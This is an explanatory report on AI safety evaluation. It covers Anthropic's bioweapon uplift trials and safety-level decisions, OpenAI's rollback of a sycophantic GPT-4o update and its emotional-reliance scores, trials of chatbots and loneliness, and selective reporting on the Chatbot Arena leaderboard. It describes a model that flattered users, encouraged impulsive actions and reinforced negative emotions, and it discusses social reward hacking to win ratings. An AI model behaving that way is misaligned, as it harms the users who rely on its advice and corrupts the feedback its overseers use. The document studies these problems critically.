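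Anthropic applied the real-world levels to the written trial to be conservative. Writing a plan is easier than carrying it out, so a model that helps a lot with the writing may help much less with the execution. But uplift is a ratio of average scores, so it has a maximum. With a control group at 25%, perfect plans would give an uplift of only 4, so no model could have reached the level of 5. The earlier criterion of 80% corresponds to an uplift of 3.2 over the same control group.

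Average scores can also understate how much a model helps with a whole project. Suppose a project has four independent steps, and a model raises the chance of completing each one from 40% to 60%. The average score rises by a factor of 1.5, but the chance of completing all four steps rises by a factor of 5, from 2.6% (0.4⁴) to 13% (0.6⁴). A limit of 2.8 on average scores would let this model through. So the written trial is cautious in one respect and lenient in another, and it isn't obvious which matters more.

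### The decision on Claude Opus 4

Under the policy in force at the time, each AI Safety Level (ASL) was a set of safeguards for models and for the company's security. All of Anthropic's earlier models had needed only ASL-2. ASL-3 applied to models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain weapons capable of causing mass casualties. It also applied if Anthropic had "not yet determined" that a model was sufficiently far below that threshold.

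That second condition put the burden of proof on the company. Most of its tests were "rule-out" evaluations, meant to show that a model was safely below the threshold. For Opus 4, they gave conflicting results.

| Evidence | Level set by Anthropic | Result for Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | 2.8 or less is acceptable, 5 or more is a significant risk | 2.53 |
| Two automated multi-step tests | Below 50% rules the threshold out, above 80% rules it in | 83% and 72% |
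| Knowledge questions | Matches or beats experts on at least 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| Multiple-choice test with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above it, but so was the previous model |
| Three days of questioning by experts | None | Substantially increased risk in some areas |

Anthropic concluded that it could rule out ASL-4, the next level up, but not ASL-3. It described the planning result as "sufficiently close" that it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the threshold. The tax adviser case would be similar if 27% of participants followed its wrong advice and the company restricted it because the trial was too small to show that the true rate was below 30%.

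Taken literally, the uplift figure therefore supported releasing the model under the old safeguards. But Anthropic had decided after Claude 3.7 Sonnet to give its next most advanced model the new protections, even if it hadn't yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted them ready before they were needed and expected to improve them through use. When it explained the activation, it emphasized that Opus 4 had performed better on several tests and that outside experts had reported it was qualitatively different from any model they had tested before.

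The Opus 4 system card lists ASL-3 as "required", while the activation report calls the step precautionary and leaves open whether the model needed it. Both descriptions make some sense, because Anthropic had not shown that the model crossed the threshold, but its policy called for stronger safeguards if the company could not rule this out. This burden of proof constrained the company more than the 2.8 figure did.

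Anthropic restricted Opus 4 narrowly. It released the model to the public with additional AI systems that monitored conversations and blocked certain information about biological weapons. Vetted organizations could get exemptions. Anthropic also strengthened its protection against theft of the model and reserved the right to remove the new measures if further testing showed they weren't needed. Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2, although its trial had used an earlier version that was probably less capable than the released one.

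Anthropic had good reason to use judgment here, since following the number alone would have meant relying on a noisy trial and ignoring several worrying results. The 2025 decision was cautious, but the same discretion would have allowed Anthropic to call an uplift of 3.0 acceptable if other tests had been reassuring.

### The laboratory trial

A plan that scores well on paper may fail in a laboratory. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a laboratory pilot that Anthropic ran in 2024 with eight people. The pilot showed no sign of uplift, but the tasks were basic and everyone did surprisingly well, including those without the model, which left little room for the model to improve results.

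Anthropic then co-sponsored a much larger trial through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers. Sentinel Bio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit, also funded the trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., February 2026) reports the results. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

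The trial included 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety filters. They worked alone on five laboratory tasks over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The staff who assessed their work didn't know which group each sample came from.

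The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI either cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

Hong and colleagues planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of participants would finish without AI and 40.4% with it. Far fewer did, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It was too hard to reveal uplift, whereas the 2024 pilot had been too easy.

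Other measures suggest that AI helped somewhat. The group with AI had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant among all participants. On one task, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, and those with AI finished about six days sooner. At 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it.

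After the trial, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the results from all five tasks. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The top of that interval is just below 2.8, Anthropic's limit for acceptable real-world uplift. But the estimate is for a single task, and gains on separate tasks can compound over a whole project, as in the four-step example.

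### Better plans and physical work

The planning trial found an uplift of 2.53, while the laboratory trial's best estimate for a typical task was 1.42. These results are compatible because the first compares average marks for written work, with partial credit, and the second compares the chances of finishing a physical task. The trials also used different participants and models.

Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognize a wrong answer or know what to ask next. On one task, the models often gave participants incorrect details. Participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without it, but the two groups asked for the right materials about equally often. If a written plan contains a mistake, a grader might still give credit for the other steps, but in a laboratory a single mistake can stop the work.

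When users seek help with biological weapons, accepting wrong advice reduces the danger, because a novice who trusts a mistaken answer gains less from the model than an expert who corrects it. Accepting wrong advice would be a bad sign with the tax adviser, so the rate of reliance can't serve as a general measure of risk.

Some skills are also hard to convey in text. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. During the trial, people with AI came to find it less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

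The participants may not have gotten the most out of the models. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for the model to analyze. However, people who used AI more did no better on the one task for which the researchers could test this. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that a leading model could enable, because someone with more skill or better tools might achieve more.

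### Cost and delay

Participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, or about 22,600 paid hours in total, and the staff and laboratory added to the cost. An adequate sample would have cost much more. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, a trial needs roughly 320 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, which is about four times as many people in total as took part.

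Computer-based trials are cheaper but still take time. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), ten people without scientific backgrounds worked on written tasks over two months, while 47 with programming experience mostly did one longer task each.

Models can change while a trial is under way. Two new models came out during the laboratory trial, including Claude Opus 4.1, which participants could use only in the final week. The last session was on August 22, 2025, and the results appeared on February 18, 2026. By then, Anthropic had published a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. Unless a company released models much more slowly so that it could wait for such a trial each time, it would be making decisions about new models with evidence about older ones.

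Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. According to a summary by Blockchain News, one problem it gave with the earlier policy was that capability thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer use those tests to argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials might have resolved the question, but stronger models arrived before the trials finished.

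A behavioral tripwire would face the same delay if it required a new trial for each version of a product. But the delay depends partly on the harm being measured. The tax adviser's trial would be far quicker than Anthropic's because it shows each participant one wrong answer instead of teaching them laboratory work.

### Anthropic's thresholds and trials since 2025

Anthropic no longer waits for proof that a new model crosses the lower threshold for biological weapons. That threshold, now called CB-1, covers models that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. The higher threshold, CB-2, covers models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. In its September 1 *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the underlying model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, "with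 some uncertainty".

Neither definition includes an uplift figure. Three weeks later, Anthropic reached the same verdict on Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model explains that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across a range of tests and shared several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2. This judgment concerns the kinds of mistakes a model makes, and no single score could trigger it.

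Human trials are still part of the evidence. In one written trial of Claude Mythos Preview, a predecessor of these models, average scores ranged from 0.27 in the control group to 0.68 with the model, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of its system card. The ratio is again about 2.5. Participants with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those with Claude Opus 4.6. *CB Threat Models*, from the same summary, reports that Anthropic judged Mythos Preview below CB-2.

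Anthropic adopted stronger safeguards in 2025 partly because of an uplift of 2.5. In 2026, it found that a much stronger model was below the next threshold, with an uplift ratio of the same size. These conclusions are consistent because the trials had different purposes, but they show that an uplift figure means little without the task and rubric used to measure it. The figures 2.8 and 5 are specific to the 2025 trials, so a regulator would have no reason to expect them to work in a rule for a new test.

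Anthropic also revised its definition of the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons, in version 3.3 of its policy in May 2026 "to better track the threat model of concern". It published a marked-up comparison with that version, so outsiders can at least see what changed, unlike with Google DeepMind's unpublished alert threshold for manipulation.

The safeguards can change while the threshold stays the same. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic changed Fable 5 to block about 85% fewer biology requests. The company wanted to stop blocking legitimate work, and it kept its restrictions on riskier fields. The strictness of a tripwire therefore depends on the safeguards it triggers as well as on the threshold. Anthropic still gives users different levels of access. Fable 5.2 is available to everyone, while Mythos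 5.2, the same model with fewer restrictions, is available to approved organizations (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

When evidence is slow to arrive, a developer can act on a forecast. In November 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it relied on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The system card for Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, had concluded that the model did not meet the threshold, though Anthropic called that assessment uncertain. A forecast can trigger preparations before a trial finishes, but outsiders will find it harder to check than a score.

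According to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on November 30 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. This restriction is much broader than the one on Claude Opus 4, and Amodei attributed it to the pace of development, not the result of a human trial.

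## OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update and its emotional reliance tests

In April 2025, a month before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update had done well in tests, including a trial with real users, but some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear.

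### From launch to rollback

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI reviewed the update before launch. Automated tests covered math, coding, chat performance and personality, while safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users. Expert staff also talked with the model in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and looking at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and usage.

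The automated results were generally good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but the review included no test for it. The testers who had doubts worried more about a change in tone and style than about sycophancy. The company had to decide whether these doubts alone justified holding back the update, and it chose to launch.

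| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | OpenAI starts releasing the update |
| Friday, April 25 | The release is complete |
| Sunday, April 27 | After two days of monitoring, staff conclude that the model isn't behaving as expected. Late that night, they change its standing instructions to limit the harm |
| Monday, April 28 | OpenAI starts a full rollback, which takes about 24 hours |
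| Friday, May 2 | OpenAI publishes its detailed explanation |

Besides flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the rollback. OpenAI mentions no preset threshold for withdrawing the update. Its staff reviewed early usage, internal signals and user feedback over the weekend and made a judgment.

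### How thumbs-up ratings changed the model

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score each response, and OpenAI adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

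A small change in the weight of a signal can have a large effect. Suppose a user asks the tax adviser about a home office deduction and clearly hopes to hear "yes", although the correct answer is "no". The candid answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, while the flattering one scores 0.5 for quality and 0.9 for approval. If approval has weight *w* and quality has the rest, the totals are

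candid: 0.8 − 0.3*w*

flattering: 0.5 + 0.4*w*.

The flattering answer scores higher when the weight on approval, *w*, is above 3/7, or about 43%. Training would therefore favor the candid answer at a weight of 40% and the flattering answer at 45%.

The A/B test was unlikely to reveal this problem because it used the same kind of ratings. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings will probably get more of them from users, whether or not it has become more useful. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025), a joint study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, describes a related risk called social reward hacking. This is the risk that an AI will exploit social cues, for example by flattering or mirroring people, to raise its ratings.

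Approval can rise while harm grows because people rate an answer before they know its consequences. The user with the home office is pleased in March and hears from the tax authority a year later. OpenAI admitted in its first statement that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. This was gaming in the sense that the measure could improve without any reduction in harm, even if nobody deliberately selected favorable results.

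Some measures of reliance would also miss a sycophantic tax adviser. Suppose 30 of 100 users wrongly believe they qualify for a deduction. A candid adviser corrects all 30, and 20 accept the correction, so 10 make a false claim. A sycophantic adviser confirms what the 30 already believe, and all 30 make a false claim. But this adviser never disagreed with anyone, so there is no switch rate to calculate, and it introduced no new errors.

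Wrong-advice acceptance would be 100%, since all 30 people followed the adviser's wrong answer. But the auditor's trial for the 30% rule might miss the change. The auditor plants the wrong answers, so the trial measures how readily people accept them, whereas a sycophantic update may mainly affect how often the adviser gives a wrong answer. To detect this, the auditor would also have to count the adviser's own errors when users hint at the answer they want.

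### The promise to block launches

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch. It committed to "blocking launches based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its review, pay more attention to expert testers and, in some cases, let volunteers try models before release.

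There is a good case for relying on judgment in decisions like this one, because people who talk with a model for hours can notice a problem that nobody has identified yet. The testers noticed something that did not show up in any of the metrics. A rule based on the existing tests would have allowed the update, and writing a better rule would have required someone to anticipate sycophancy and find a way to measure it.

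But the testers' warning was vague, and its value is easy to overestimate in hindsight. OpenAI doesn't say how many testers had doubts, or how often they have similar doubts about updates that turn out to be fine. If they feel uneasy about half of all updates, blocking all of those could stop many harmless ones. The people who decided to launch had also heard the testers' concerns and made a judgment call.

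An outsider would also struggle to show that OpenAI had broken its promise. The promise clearly has a consequence and implies that OpenAI is the enforcer, but it doesn't specify the other four parts of a usable tripwire: a measure, a population, a threshold and a decision rule. If OpenAI released another model despite its testers' doubts, it could truthfully say that it had considered those doubts and found them unconvincing.

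A company could make such judgments easier to check without turning them into a test score. For example, each expert tester could vote for or against a launch before seeing the A/B results. The company could commit to publishing the count and explaining any launch that more than a quarter of the testers opposed. It would still make the decision, but outsiders would know when it had overruled them.

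### Emotional reliance scores

In October 2025, OpenAI added a test of "emotional reliance" to its standard safety tests for new models. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the concern that some people become attached to the model at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations. In one of its examples, a user says they like talking to AI more than to real people. The desired reply is warm but makes clear that ChatGPT isn't a replacement for other people.

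In the test, the model replies to difficult conversations, and an AI grader checks whether each reply breaks OpenAI's policy on unhealthy attachment. The score is the share of replies that comply. The test measures the model's output rather than users' behavior, so a threshold on the score could only be a stand-in for a behavioral tripwire.

Clinicians also disagree about what a good reply is. When they rated replies about mental health, emotional reliance and suicide, they agreed with one another 71–77% of the time.

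The first published scores showed a large improvement. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gave the August version of ChatGPT's default model 0.507 and the October version 0.976. Sixteen days later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) gave the same two versions 0.688 and 0.986. OpenAI had warned that the new tests might change. With a pass mark of 0.6, the August version would have failed on its first score but passed on its second.

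#### Later launches

At several launches since then, OpenAI has reported that the new model scored lower than the previous one. By May 2026 it had changed the test for its text models, as OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) explains. An AI now plays a difficult user in a long conversation, and the score counts all of the model's replies rather than only the last one. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) covers a new voice model, and its *GPT-5.6* (2026) covers an August update to ChatGPT.

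| New model | Test | Previous model's score | New model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant, November 2025 | Difficult cases from real use | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | Simulated users | 0.995 | 0.963 |
| GPT-Live-1, July 2026 | Voice prompts from real users | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| GPT-Live-1, July 2026 | Synthetic voice prompts | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | Simulated users | 0.989 | 0.961 |

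OpenAI released all four models. It said the declines for GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-Live-1 were not statistically significant. In tests with simulated users, GPT-5.6 Sol declined significantly only on self-harm, from 0.967 to 0.901. OpenAI added that undesirable replies about self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance had not increased in tests with live users.

Differences between scores close to 1 can look smaller than they are. GPT-5.6 Sol broke the policy in 39 of every 1,000 replies, compared with 11 for its predecessor. If violations were independent, about 80% of 20-reply conversations with the predecessor would contain none (0.989^20), compared with about 45% for GPT-5.6 Sol (0.961^20). Violations probably cluster in certain conversations, which would make both percentages higher. OpenAI chooses cases that are difficult for its models, so these error rates don't apply to ordinary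 use.

#### The two GPT-Live-1 tests

If the pass mark were 0.85, GPT-Live-1 would fail the test on prompts from real users, where it scored 0.82, and pass the test on synthetic prompts, where it scored 0.91. The old voice model would have the opposite results, with 0.88 on prompts from real users and 0.72 on synthetic prompts.

OpenAI generated the synthetic prompts from its safety policies to cover rare and clearly defined risks. It warns that good results on them may not carry over to real use. Prompts from real users are often more ambiguous, with longer conversation histories and persistent attempts to steer the model, and the failures can be subtler and less severe. The real prompts seem more relevant to a rule about emotional reliance, because attachment is likely to develop over long and ambiguous conversations.

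OpenAI built the test from real prompts, focusing on cases that its existing voice models had handled poorly. GPT-Live-1 scored lower than the old model even though this selection should favor a new model, which may do well on some prompts simply because they were chosen for the old model's mistakes.

The decline might still be due to chance. OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts, but a drop from 0.88 to 0.82 would normally be significant with about 300 prompts, so the test was probably smaller than that. With 200 prompts, the 95% interval for the change would run from a drop of about 13 points to a rise of 1 point. Such a result is compatible with the new model being no worse or much worse.

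Comparing each model only with its predecessor could also miss a gradual decline, since each drop might be too small to be significant. The emotional reliance scores haven't fallen steadily so far. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant twice after its launch, and its score rose from 0.965 to 0.989 by June 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol, which then replaced it, scored 0.961.

#### No published pass mark

OpenAI writes that it tests models without additional safeguards to make sure their behavior meets "our safety bar", but it does not say what score meets that bar. It also cautions against comparing results across system cards, because its policies, graders and data change. Outsiders can therefore see that a score fell, but they cannot tell how far it would have to fall before OpenAI blocked a launch.

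OpenAI has decent reasons not to base a launch decision on one score. The tests are deliberately hard, and its measurements on live users sometimes show the opposite result. At launch, GPT-5.1 Thinking scored slightly worse than its predecessor on the emotional reliance test (0.785 compared with 0.812), but a preliminary A/B test showed an improvement with high statistical confidence. For GPT-5.1 Instant, both the test score and the A/B test suggested a decline, although OpenAI had low confidence in the A/B result. It launched the model and promised to investigate further.

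None of these launches clearly broke OpenAI's May 2025 promise, since the company had never said that a lower score would count as a problem. OpenAI could make the promise more enforceable by freezing one version of the test, publishing the number of conversations in it, and requiring evidence that a new model scores no more than, say, 3 points below a fixed baseline. It could still change the test if it ran the old and new versions side by side for one launch.

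### Measuring attachment in 0.15% of users

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users and 0.03% of messages show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* put the number of weekly users at more than 800 million, so 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people.

To make the estimate, OpenAI wrote a detailed guide to healthy and concerning use and looked for signs of concerning use in ChatGPT's traffic. It calls this an initial analysis that may change materially as its methods and users' behavior change.

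Phang and colleagues used a similar approach in their earlier study. A language model first checked whether a conversation involved any of five broad themes, such as loneliness or possible dependence. If it did, the model looked for more specific signs, such as affectionate language. The researchers ran these classifiers on more than 3 million conversations without anyone reading them. In one version, a single flagged message flagged the whole conversation. This produces more false positives in long conversations, so the measured rate could rise just because people were talking longer.

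#### False positives

For rare conditions, even a very accurate classifier can produce many false positives. OpenAI acknowledges this and says it has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases.

Suppose 100 of every 100,000 users are too attached to ChatGPT. A classifier detects 80 of them and wrongly flags 70 of the other 99,900. Nearly half of the 150 people it flags (0.15% of all users) are false positives, even though it wrongly flags only 0.07% of the users who aren't too attached.

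If a new version of the classifier wrongly flags 120 people instead of 70, the measured rate rises to 0.20% even though nobody's behavior has changed. That would set off a tripwire at 0.18%. The company could also avoid the tripwire by making the classifier stricter about whom it flags. A usable rule would therefore have to specify the classifier in advance and have clinicians check a sample of the people it flags and some of those it doesn't.

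#### How many people a test would need

Suppose a company wants to know whether an update has increased the share of overly attached users from 0.15% to 0.20%, an increase of a third. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people in each group has to be

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

where *p*₁ is 0.0015 and *p*₂ is 0.0020. This gives about 110,000 people per group. If the rates were a hundred times higher, at 15% and 20%, about 900 per group would be enough.

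Recruiting 220,000 paid participants for every update isn't realistic, so such a tripwire would have to use live traffic. That many people are less than 0.03% of ChatGPT's weekly users, but the 110,000 given the new model would be using it before anyone knew whether it was safe. If the rate rose to 0.20%, about 55 more of them would show signs of unhealthy attachment than with the old model. Releasing the same model to 800 million people without a test would cause about 400,000 more to show these signs, so a trial of this size seems much better, provided the company can quickly withdraw the update.

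OpenAI said that undesired replies were so rare, and its A/B tests for GPT-5.1 so small, that the results had "wide error bars". It continued to measure after the launch, which gives more precise results but can no longer prevent the release.

With hundreds of millions of users, chance has almost no effect on the rate, but the rate might still rise after a launch because of a holiday or a wave of new users. A company can allow for this by keeping a random group of users on the old model and comparing them with users of the new model over the same weeks. The comparison would also need to last long enough for attachment to develop, and a few days is probably too short.

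### Trials of chatbot use and loneliness

The OpenAI and MIT researchers also ran a four-week randomized trial in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial in detail. The researchers assigned each participant to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and one of three conversation types (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

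In the revised version of their paper, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects of the assigned conditions. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in.

The trial could have missed modest effects. With about 327 people for each kind of chatbot, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.22 standard deviations between two kinds, without adjusting for how lonely people were at the start. It was also far too small to study rare cases of strong attachment, because at a rate of 0.15%, only one or two of the 981 participants would have been affected.

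Phang and colleagues had described the same trial somewhat more favorably, reporting that voice models were associated with better well-being after controlling for usage time. That adjustment is risky because the type of chatbot may affect how long people talk. If an engaging voice leads people to talk longer and this makes them lonelier, controlling for time removes part of the harm from the comparison.

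The link between heavy use and worse outcomes also appeared in ChatGPT's live traffic. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of emotional conversations, so an average over all users could hide a problem in this group. But heavy use may not have caused the worse outcomes, since lonely people may turn to chatbots more.

A longer study, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. Greater social use of chatbots predicted more loneliness later, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict how connected they later felt. The study was not randomized, so other changes in people's lives could explain part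 of these patterns.

All the participants in the OpenAI and MIT trial used ChatGPT, so the trial couldn't show whether they would have been better off without it. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) made that comparison in France in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* They asked half of their participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the other half continued as usual. The first group became lonelier and less satisfied with life than the control group, reported more depressed feelings and ate more dinners alone.

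This trial lasted no longer than the one by OpenAI and MIT but was more than twelve times as large, with 12,365 participants. Fréget, Reshef and Senik's *Pre-Analysis Plan* (2026) had called for about 4,000 people per group to remain at the end, enough for an 80% chance of detecting an effect on loneliness of 0.06 standard deviations. Detecting the rise in attachment would take far more people, 110,000 per group, because only one or two people in a thousand show heightened attachment, while everyone has a loneliness score.

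The French result doesn't show what would happen to people who choose freely when to use a chatbot. The harm might also come from thinking about personal problems every day, with or without an AI. A smaller trial, UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), compared a chatbot with other daily activities. For two weeks, 296 new university students texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI or wrote a one-sentence journal entry each day. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. The choice of comparison group could therefore determine whether a chatbot appears harmful or just ineffective under a loneliness tripwire.

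*Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the French participants rated their conversations as enjoyable, and on average as more pleasant than the control group did. Yet the conversations seem to have made them lonelier. A company that judged the chatbots by such ratings would have concluded that the daily conversations were going well.

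## Selective reporting on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023 and is now called Arena, is a website that ranks AI models by asking the public which of two answers is better. A high position brings a company a lot of publicity, so companies on the leaderboard have good reason to pursue users' approval deliberately. OpenAI's sycophantic update, by contrast, became better at winning approval by accident. The leaderboard has no threshold that restricts a model, but it's a useful public example of what companies do when a count of people's choices affects their business.

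### How votes become a ranking

A Chatbot Arena user types a prompt, gets answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie. Arena counts only votes cast before the user sees the models' names.

A simple win rate would favor models that happened to face weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that gives each AI model a strength θ. The chance that model *i* beats model *j* is

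θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ).

Software finds the strengths that best fit all the votes and converts each strength θ into a score of 1000 + 400 log₁₀ θ. A model with a 400-point lead should win ten times for every loss, while one with a 50-point lead should win about 57% of the time. After *n* votes against opponents as strong as itself, a model's score has a standard error of about 347/√*n*, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes.

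### The private tests

Companies can test unreleased models on Chatbot Arena under code names, and Arena publishes a score only if the company releases the model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) investigated how much this helps companies, using several sources of data that covered 2 million votes and 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers have a stake in the findings because they work at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard.

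*The Leaderboard Illusion* looked for private tests by collecting about 5,800 matchups from Chatbot Arena between January and March 2025 and asking the unnamed models who had made them. It attributed 27 models to Meta and 10 to Google, but these counts are approximate because a model can be wrong about its maker. Meta's tests came just before it launched its Llama 4 models. According to the paper's conference version, the provider with 27 private variants then made one model public, which ranked second.

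The researchers also submitted models of their own to see how far two scores could differ.

| Models submitted | Lower score | Higher score | Other models in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B | 1052 | 1069 | 4 |
| Two versions of Aya-Vision-32B | 1059 | 1097 | 9 |

The scores had margins of error of roughly 20 to 30 points, so a 17-point gap between identical copies is unsurprising. If Cohere had published only the higher score, the model would still have moved past four competitors. In a simulation, a company that tested 20 different variants could expect its best one to score about 50 points higher than a single submission.

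### Arena's reply

Arena replied that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could test as many variants as the site had room for. It had helped Cohere test nine in the first months of 2025, more than it had tested for xAI or OpenAI. It estimated that choosing among 50 tests would add only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this advantage would disappear as new votes came in.

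The two estimates differ so much mainly because Arena's 11 points measure only the effect of luck among identical models, while the 50 points also include real differences between variants. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from Arena's operators, objects to combining luck with real differences, since helping a company find its best model is "part of a benchmark's job". The note responds to an earlier simulation that showed a gain of 100 points and drew scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen. The revised simulation generates individual votes, but its result still depends on how much the variants differ in quality.

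A rough calculation supports Arena on the role of luck. If a company tests 50 identical models with a standard error of 6.3 points, the best score will on average be about 14 points too high. If the models' true scores instead differ with a standard deviation of 20 points, the best observed score will on average be about 47 points above the mean, of which about 43 points are real and only 4 are luck.

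But "real" here means only that Arena's voters prefer the variant. When Arena adjusted for the length and formatting of answers in 2024, the rankings shifted noticeably. GPT-4o-mini, for example, fell below most of the leading models.

### Llama 4

In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick appeared on the leaderboard in an "experimental" version that differed from the one Meta released. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They also published more than 2,000 of the model's matchups. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

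The released version ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when Arena tested it. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* quotes a post that put it in 32nd place.

Meta hadn't clearly broken a rule. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Arena did not specifically forbid customized models, and Meta had labeled this one as experimental. However, Meta did not mention that the result didn't apply to the version people could download. Yann LeCun later said, as he was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports these remarks, but it also notes that LeCun had almost no involvement with Meta's language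 models after the first Llama.

### Changes to the rules

Arena has since adopted some protections. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, in September 2025 it added a filter that removes votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns. A day later, it began marking the scores of anonymously tested models as "preliminary" until they receive enough new votes after release. In its original reply, Arena had planned to do this only for companies that tested more than ten models in parallel, and had specified 2,000 new votes. The adopted rule covers more models but doesn't specify how many votes are enough.

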